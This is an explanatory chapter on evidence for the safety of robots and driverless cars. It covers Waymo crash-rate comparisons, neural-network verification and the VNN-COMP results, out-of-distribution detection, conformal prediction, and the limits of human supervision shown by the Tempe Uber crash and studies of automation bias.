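Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, probably because a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference.

For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19% above the human rate, but this is based on three crashes and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger count is more informative, though it comes from the company itself.

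### Is the comparison fair?

Dividing crashes by miles allows a comparison with human drivers, but not necessarily a valid one. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the result still depends on how researchers construct the human benchmark, on geography, and on operating conditions.

San Francisco shows how large this effect can be. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the injury crash rate for human drivers there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes reported to police across the whole urban area. Waymo uses only the county, gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and adds unreported injury crashes, which it estimates at 32% of the total. Each of these choices is reasonable, but together with other differences in method, they make Waymo's benchmark about five times as high.

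However, Waymo's own injury rate in the city is 47% lower than even the low IIHS benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's rate, 0.67 per million miles, includes minor injuries that IIHS left out. The data therefore support a lower injury rate for Waymo much more firmly than any particular estimate of the difference.

Critics also point out that driverless cars have fewer people in them to hurt, since they have no driver and often no passengers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 IIHS crashes were empty. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less frequent, the same reduction as for injuries. This is a good reply, but Waymo has no equally good one about time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers don't separate night from day.

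Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are chosen. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not make a car "safe". In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company set out to define a benchmark based on a competent, safe driver, and admitted that this was not simple. Its public page uses the average because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo adds that the page measures the effect on today's roads and that it uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

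It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but an average human driver would have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities alone. Its total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's calculation assumes one unchanging driver with no fatal crash, and Waymo's total combines miles driven by many software releases.

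One company's safety record doesn't show how safe another company's vehicles are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile and Cruise considerably more often. Nobody outside the companies can repeat that comparison for the whole industry. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily while others do not, and that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

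### Injury data for robots

Robots have no safety record comparable to Waymo's. In 2023 Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reported finding 41 robot-related deaths in American workplace fatality records from 1992 to 2017, most of them involving stationary robots. In 2024 Nathan Sanders and colleagues counted 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that employers sent to the federal safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, and the typical injury was a broken leg or foot.

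Nobody recorded how many hours the robots worked near people, so these counts do not give a rate. The severe-injury reports cover only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and leave out states that run their own safety agencies. Most of the robots in them probably followed fixed programs, so the reports provide little evidence about robots that use a learned policy.

There appears to be no public count of injuries and working hours for humanoids. Suppose a maker announces that 100 of its humanoids worked single shifts for a year, a total of 200,000 hours, and injured nobody. The 3/n upper bound on their injury rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 150 times as high as 10⁻⁷. The fleet could average three injuries a year and still, by luck, have a year with none. If buyers required makers to publish their robots' working hours near people and every contact with a person, buyers could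 begin to compare makers.

### Clean records and deliberate attacks

All these figures apply only to the software that was running and the places where it ran. Waymo's analysis covers surface streets in five urban areas without much snow, so it doesn't measure performance on motorways or in a Minneapolis winter. After an update, the owner has to decide how much of the old record still applies before approving the robot again.

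A clean record is even weaker evidence that a system can withstand an attack, because the 3/n bound assumes that the next hour will resemble the earlier ones, and an attacker deliberately chooses conditions unlike those in the record.

A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, usually produces a list of flaws, each with a severity score. Testers often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how bad a flaw is from 0 to 10, but not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

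| | Reliability test | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Failures per hour or per demand, with an interval | Flaws found, with severity scores |
| Conditions | Typical use | Whatever the testers think will break the system |
| Meaning of a clean result | The failure rate is probably below a limit | These testers found nothing with the time and access they had |
| What makes it outdated | A change in the system or its use | The same, or a new attack on an unchanged system |

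Success rates are meaningful for one fixed attack. When researchers held a printed patch in front of a robot arm for 50 attempts, they could calculate a confidence interval for the result. But the interval applies only to that patch on that arm. It can't be extended to attacks in general, because no one can draw a random sample from all the attacks people might invent.

When a security test finds no flaws, the effort behind it matters more than the number of attempts. Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on a Unitree robot and found two ways to take control of it, so a two-week test might well have missed both. A warehouse that commissions such a test should ask the testers to state how long they worked, whether they had the source code, and which boundaries they tried to cross. The next team can then check and try to beat a claim such as "Two people spent six weeks trying to reach the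 scanner's settings from the ordering system, with full documentation, and failed."

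## Verifying neural networks and recognising unfamiliar inputs

Testing can't show that a robot resists attacks in general, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set at once, including the ones an attacker would choose. For a neural network f, such a proof has the form

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P,

where X is a set of inputs that engineers have written down and P is a property of the output. Suppose a small network in the warehouse robot sets its speed limit from the distance to the nearest object and the weight of the load. X could be all distances below 1 metre with loads up to 5 kilograms, and P could be "the limit is at most 0.3 metres per second". X contains infinitely many inputs, so no test campaign could try them all.

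A verifier is a program that searches X for an input that violates P. It may prove that no such input exists, or it may find one, called a counterexample, which engineers can confirm by running it through the network. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

### Bounding the output

Many networks are built from neurons that add up weighted inputs and apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, a neuron might compute h = ReLU(2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. These two calculations are enough to prove that h lies in [0.5, 1.1] for every combination of a and b in those ranges.

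These bounds are exact, but they loosen as the network gets deeper. Suppose the network also has a neuron k = ReLU(a − b), which lies in [0.1, 0.5], and its output is y = h − k. Subtracting the intervals puts y between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. In fact y = (2a − b) − (a − b) = a, so it stays within [0.4, 0.6]. The calculated range is five times too wide because it combines the lowest h, which needs a = 0.4, with the highest k, which needs a = 0.6. Each further layer can repeat this error on ranges that are already too wide. After a dozen layers the bounds may be too wide to prove anything, even if the network behaves correctly.

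Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem. If P requires y to stay below 0.9, the upper bound of 1 is too high to prove it, so the verifier halves the ranges of a and b and recalculates the bounds for each of the four resulting boxes.

| a | b | h | k | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
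| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

No box goes above 0.8, which proves P. If one box had still reached 0.9, the verifier would have split only that one further.

Halving every input gives 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, but for an image with 150,528 colour values the number of boxes would have more than 45,000 digits. With images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, treating "z is positive" and "z is negative" as separate cases so that the ReLU is a simple linear function in each. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a useful verifier has to settle nearly all of them without checking each one. The best tools also store bounds as formulas in the original inputs instead of as numbers. In the example, b would then cancel and the verifier would find y =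 a without any splitting.

### The aircraft networks

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes and worried that it was too large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that fit into less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

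Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could check for such errors. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. The algorithm allows a neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the remaining neurons' values often determined which case applied to each.

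Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Checking another property took almost 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the remaining four. They also found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice. When the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict", but it did neither. This confirmed a problem also seen in simulation, and the plan was to retrain the network.

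In another case, the fault was in the property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Experts had written a requirement they did not want, even though the networks have only five inputs, all with a physical meaning.

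None of these proofs shows that two aircraft will avoid colliding, because that also depends on how they move after the advice. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

### What verifiers can solve in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. A tool solves a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample, and 1,182 of the winner's solutions were counterexamples.

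The winner and two other tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The limit was 116 seconds per problem, and the winner solved many in about two seconds, though on much newer hardware than Reluplex had used.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved by the winner | Disproved | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice meets the ten requirements | 139 | 47 | 186 |
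| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |

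The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner solved every problem on it, but some of those problems involved changing only a single pixel. The transformers were much harder, even though they are tiny. They have two or three layers and classify 32 by 32 pixel images with only about 60% accuracy. Their attention mechanism multiplies computed values together, which makes it harder to bound than a ReLU.

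Robot policies are mostly large transformers. OpenVLA-7B, the openly available policy that was misled by a printed patch while controlling an industrial arm, has about 7 billion parameters, over 90,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. A proof would also have to cover camera images, an instruction in words and hundreds of successive movements, which is far beyond any result in the competition.

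The changes these proofs cover can also be small. In the indoor recognition problems, which are meant for robots, the camera moves by distances such as 10 micrometres. The warehouse robot travels that far in about 7 millionths of a second at full speed.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in pixel values, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier proved that no such change could cause an error. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

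Some problems in the competition cover a system's movement as well as a network's single output. In one set, the task is to determine whether a controller keeps a simplified drone stable, and the winner solved all 80 problems. To make this possible, a small network trained to approximate the equations of flight represents the drone's motion. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show that it matches the real drone's motion closely enough.

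### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. The winner made only one error in 3,373, but it is still worrying because it came in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and engineers rarely know beforehand whether a counterexample exists.

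False proofs can also go unnoticed, because the organisers can normally penalise one only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the overall winner managed 123. This could be a real advance, but the people who set these problems had removed most cases where a counterexample was easy to find, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

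Rounding is another difficulty, because verifiers often reason about exact numbers, whereas the robot's computer rounds after each operation. Two computers may round differently, so an output very close to a limit can pass on one and fail on the other. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their rounding checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. One remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. Such proofs would be especially valuable for tools like Vibecheck, the runner-up, whose developers built it in two months using an AI coding assistant.

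### No formula for a person

Even a better verifier could not prove that a detector finds every person, because the proof would need a formula that defines, in terms of pixels, which images contain a person. No such formula is available, and if there were one, the robot could use it instead of the detector.

Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for every image x′ within a small distance of a known image x:

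if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

This rules out adversarial examples within ε of x, but it doesn't show that the label is right. Suppose the detector outputs "no person" for an image of a worker crouching on a shelf. A verifier might prove that no change of up to 2/255 alters this output, but the worker would still be in danger. Testers can avoid this by starting only from images that the detector gets right, but somebody has to label those images, and the proof doesn't cover other images of crouching workers.

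The sets are also too small to contain the images the robot will see. A second photograph of the same aisle, taken a moment later, usually differs from the first by more than 2/255 at many pixels. A team could prove robustness around 10,000 stored images and still have no image from the next shift fall inside a proved region. An image containing a printed patch also lies outside these regions.

One way to get larger and more meaningful sets is to describe images through a generator, a network that produces pictures from a few numbers. In one set of competition problems, a generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The winner proved this for 8 of the 21 problems,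 found counterexamples for 12 and left one unresolved. This method lets a computer handle a set like "every image of a car at this distance", but only for images that the generator can draw, so the proof does not cover a car with a mattress on its roof if the generator never learned to draw one.

Engineers are more likely to get a meaningful proof if the network's inputs are physical quantities. The imaginary speed-limit network receives a distance and a weight, so its requirement is easy to state, and it could be as small as an ACAS Xu network. The robot can also check during operation whether its current inputs lie in X by comparing each number with its limits. The proof would still depend on the distance sensor being accurate.

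### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A robot can't check exactly whether a camera image belongs to a set that engineers have examined. Developers can instead add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. It computes a score s(x) for how unusual an image x is and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. One common score measures how far the image's activations, the numbers computed inside the network, are from those recorded for training images. Another measures how much the outputs of several networks trained on the same task disagree.

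Researchers evaluate a detector by counting how many unfamiliar images it catches and how many familiar ones it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold t catches more unfamiliar images but causes more false alarms. The most common summary measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

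A detector with good scores may still be hard to use. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If a robot checks one image a second and stops at every alarm, it will stop needlessly about 180 times an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce needless stops, but the robot would react more slowly.

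The scores also depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose. Telling a warehouse from a beach is easy, so a high AUROC on that test is no evidence that the robot will notice when its camera has slipped by two degrees, as it needs to.

Unfamiliarity alone is not a reliable sign of danger. A poster on a shelf may be new to the robot and harmless, while a crouching worker in brown overalls may produce activations much like those of a cardboard box. For this reason, some roboticists try to predict failure directly. In 2025 Qiao Gu and colleagues presented SAFE, a detector that uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action model to estimate how likely the current attempt is to fail. They trained it on successful and failed attempts and tested it with three policies, including OpenVLA and π0, in simulation and on real arms. It detected failures better overall than the methods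 they compared it with, including on tasks that were not in its training data. That is encouraging, because a robot will meet new tasks. However, SAFE needs examples of failure to learn from, and it would be unacceptable to collect them by letting a robot hit people. Like any monitor that depends on the policy it monitors, it may also miss a danger that the policy's activations do not reflect.

As *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes, detecting unfamiliar inputs helps only if the rest of the system acts on the result.

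### Conformal prediction

Instead of an alarm, engineers may want a margin of error they can justify. Conformal prediction adds one to the output of any model, however the model works inside. For a chosen error rate α, it produces a set C(x) such that

P(true value lies in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the data used to calibrate it and the data met in use are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that every order of the cases is equally likely, so nobody could tell from the data alone which cases came from calibration and which from use.

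Suppose the robot estimates the distance to the nearest person, and engineers choose α = 0.05. They record 99 encounters in the warehouse, measure the true distance in each with a separate instrument, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. They then take the error at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95. If that error is 12 centimetres, the robot reports its estimate plus or minus 12 centimetres. When it estimates 2 metres, the person should be between 1.88 and 2.12 metres away.

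A new encounter adds one error to the 99 already recorded, making 100. If the errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions when they are ranked by size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This proof does not require the model to be good, but a poor model gets a wider range.

The range will be wrong in up to one encounter in twenty, which is far too often for a safety function. Engineers can choose a smaller α, but an α of one in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration encounters, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list. Conformal prediction therefore needs large amounts of data for very low failure rates, just as statistical testing does.

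The 95% is also an average over all encounters. Suppose 4% of encounters involve a crouching worker and the range is wrong every time. If it is right in 99% of the others, the overall rate is 0.96 × 99%, or about 95%, and the guarantee still holds. Engineers can calibrate separately for crouching workers, but only if they have thought of that group and collected enough examples. They also have to count encounters rather than images, because a hundred images of the same packer are not independent cases.

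Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. If new lamps double every error, a range of 12 centimetres covers only the encounters whose error used to be below 6 centimetres. If 70% of encounters had errors that small, the robot is now right 70% of the time but still labels its range 95%. Engineers can correct for a shift whose form they know by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Other versions of the method widen the range after each miss, which requires someone to tell the robot the true distance afterwards.

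An attacker can make the guarantee worthless by designing a printed patch that makes people appear a metre further away. The error can then exceed 12 centimetres in every encounter where the patch is visible. The 99 calibration encounters contained no patches, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this will happen.

Conformal prediction can also set the alarm threshold of a failure detector, as Gu and colleagues did with SAFE. They calibrated it on successful attempts, which limits how many successful attempts set off a false alarm. This does not limit how many failures the detector misses, which is what matters to a packer.

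### Which claims the methods support

For the warehouse robot, these methods could support claims like those in the middle column, but not those on the right.

| Method | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | For every measured distance below 1 metre, the speed-limit network allows at most 0.3 metres per second | The measured distance is correct, or the detector recognises people |
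| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | In tests with dim light and displaced cameras, the monitor caught 95% of the altered images and flagged 5% of normal ones | The robot will notice every situation it can't handle |
| Conformal prediction | In at least 95% of encounters like those used for calibration, the person is within the reported range | The range is right for this person, or under attack |

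Of these methods, only verification gives results that still hold when an attacker chooses the inputs, as long as the inputs stay within the stated set. It therefore suits small components with numerical inputs, such as the speed-limit network or a filter that corrects the policy's commands. The camera-based policy is still too large to verify and lacks a complete specification. Detection and conformal prediction can make it slow down earlier or keep more distance, but they can't replace the scanner, and neither can the safety filters.

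## Human supervision and when it fails

When a monitor flags an unfamiliar scene, many companies plan to have a person decide what the robot does next. In the warehouse, a supervisor might watch eight robots on a screen, with a stop button for each. Some laws require this kind of oversight for high-risk AI. The oversight protects the packers only if the supervisor notices dangerous failures in time to act on them.

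### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A supervisor who trusts a robot beyond its abilities will watch it too little, and one who trusts it too little will keep stopping it unnecessarily. Lee and See add that trust should differ between functions and change over time. For example, a supervisor might rely on the robot to carry closed boxes but watch it closely in a crowded aisle or after an update.

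Researchers measure trust, which is an attitude, with questionnaires. They measure reliance, which is a behaviour, by recording what people do when the automation is right and when it is wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject.

Suppose an AI system gives a supervisor 200 recommendations to let a robot proceed, and 20 of them are wrong. She rejects 9 of the 180 correct recommendations (5% under-reliance) and accepts 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70% over-reliance). She makes the right decision 177 times, three fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation. Her supervision may still be worthwhile, because the six dangerous movements she prevented could matter more than the nine needless stops.

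Some experimenters ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. This lets the experimenters distinguish people who gave up a correct answer from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

### Following bad advice

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While each volunteer filled in a questionnaire, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an unfamiliar doorway instead of the marked exit the volunteer had come in through.

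All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Two tried to go in, two stood beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and only two left by the marked exit.

The groups were small. Even if a fifth of people would ignore a robot that had got lost, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 13 did. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

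Later work found similar behaviour with much larger samples. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked more than 500 people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission, then had a robot agree or disagree at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their answers, and their accuracy fell.

Professionals over-rely on advice too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the supplied rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

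An operator in a control room can also make mistakes when the automation gives no advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation. Those without an automated aid responded to 97% of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey in which 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could, so they are unlikely to have decided who should supervise those systems.

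### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

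| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The class changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
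| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | – |
| 0.02 | – | Takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour). Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators trained for such pedestrians and routinely encountered them.

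Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the car's permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber expected the operator to handle such emergencies. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two radars interfered with each other. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

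The operator had covered the route 73 times in self-driving mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors.

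Uber had good reason to doubt that its operators always watched the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it checked the in-car videos infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. During that period it also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

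In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term only partly fits this case because the operator could have looked up. However, Uber had made one person's attention its main safeguard and rarely checked it.

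### Is there time to help?

A person can prevent harm only if

t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_machine ≤ t_harm.

The first three terms apply to the person. The fourth, t_machine, is how long before the collision the brakes must engage. t_harm is the time left before the collision when the danger first becomes visible.

In a 2000 review, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. The car in Tempe was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and the police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate it needed about 22 metres to stop, so the brakes had to engage at least 1.1 seconds before impact. A surprised operator would have had to notice the woman 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time.

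The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even with an immediate alert, a surprised operator could not have stopped the car in time. Automatic braking might have, since at the limit of the tyres' grip the car needed roughly the remaining distance to stop. Uber's design instead relied on the operator to respond during that second, but did not alert her.

Drivers who are not watching the road at all need longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet were slower, and those who had already practised a takeover were faster. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) told 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, the drivers took between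 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

Drivers given less warning respond faster but less well, as Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 when they compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds. Studies usually measure takeover time only up to the driver's first action, before the driver has full control. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

The warehouse supervisor has less time than any of these drivers. If a packer steps out 1.2 metres in front of a robot that is moving at full speed and needs 37.5 centimetres to stop, the robot must start braking within 0.55 seconds. A surprised supervisor would need about 1.5 seconds to react, and the robot would have covered 2.25 metres by then. Her button may help when a robot behaves oddly in an empty aisle, but it cannot count as protection against this collision.

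A slow chemical process gives people more time. If a tank has 20 cubic metres of free space and fills one cubic metre a minute faster than it empties, it will overflow in 20 minutes. An operator who takes 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to find the stuck valve and 4 to close another by hand still has 8 minutes left. Engineers often assume in their risk calculations that a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, even when there is enough time.

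Operators can use the time they have to respond only if they can find the alarm that matters. A refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded in 1994, about five hours after a lightning storm disturbed the plant. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

AI can also act so quickly that operators have little time to respond. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report on AI in plants, recommends limiting how fast the AI can change a value, which would slow such an escalation. He also recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits. Neither check depends on anyone paying attention.

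### Help from a distance

Driverless taxis have no operator on board, so companies employ remote assistants. When a Waymo car's software cannot reliably determine how to proceed, it sends a question and camera images to an assistant, who can answer or suggest a path. The software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. This works for a car stopped at confusing roadworks, but it cannot prevent a collision one second away, because sending the images and reading the question would take longer.

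Remote assistance also relies on few cars needing help at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met so many dark traffic lights that their requests for confirmation piled up. Waymo said the delays added to congestion, although its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

The same thing could happen with one assistant for 40 warehouse robots. If each robot asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, the assistant is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If the lights fail and every robot asks six times an hour, the assistant will have four hours of work every hour. The robots must therefore be able to wait safely, which includes keeping clear of fire exits.

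### Losing the ability to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work through which operators keep their skills, then leaves them the unusual situations that need those skills most. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to read instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, but many had trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without the computer's map.

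Early evidence suggests that AI has a similar effect. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

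Industrial plants need people who can run the process by hand after a cyberattack, as some American water utilities had to in July 2026. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports on a survey of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said they could run their critical processes safely by hand for over 48 hours, while 34% thought they could partly do so and 40% did not know.

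Every security chief who answered a smaller survey expected their plant to keep running if its office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. However, they said that only 58% of their cyber exercises required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to take part, compared with 83% for the IT security team. They may be confident partly because many of the exercises did not require the people who would have to run the plant manually.

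The 15% figure is respondents' estimate of what their organisations could do. It does not measure loss of skill, because a plant may also fail for lack of staff or hand-operated valves. In an earlier survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in reduced or manual mode. The two surveys used different questions, so the figures do not show a decline. A plan for reduced running may also cover only a few hours.

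### Do explanations help?

Showing supervisors how an AI arrived at its advice may not stop them from following wrong advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with people who judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions, using an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

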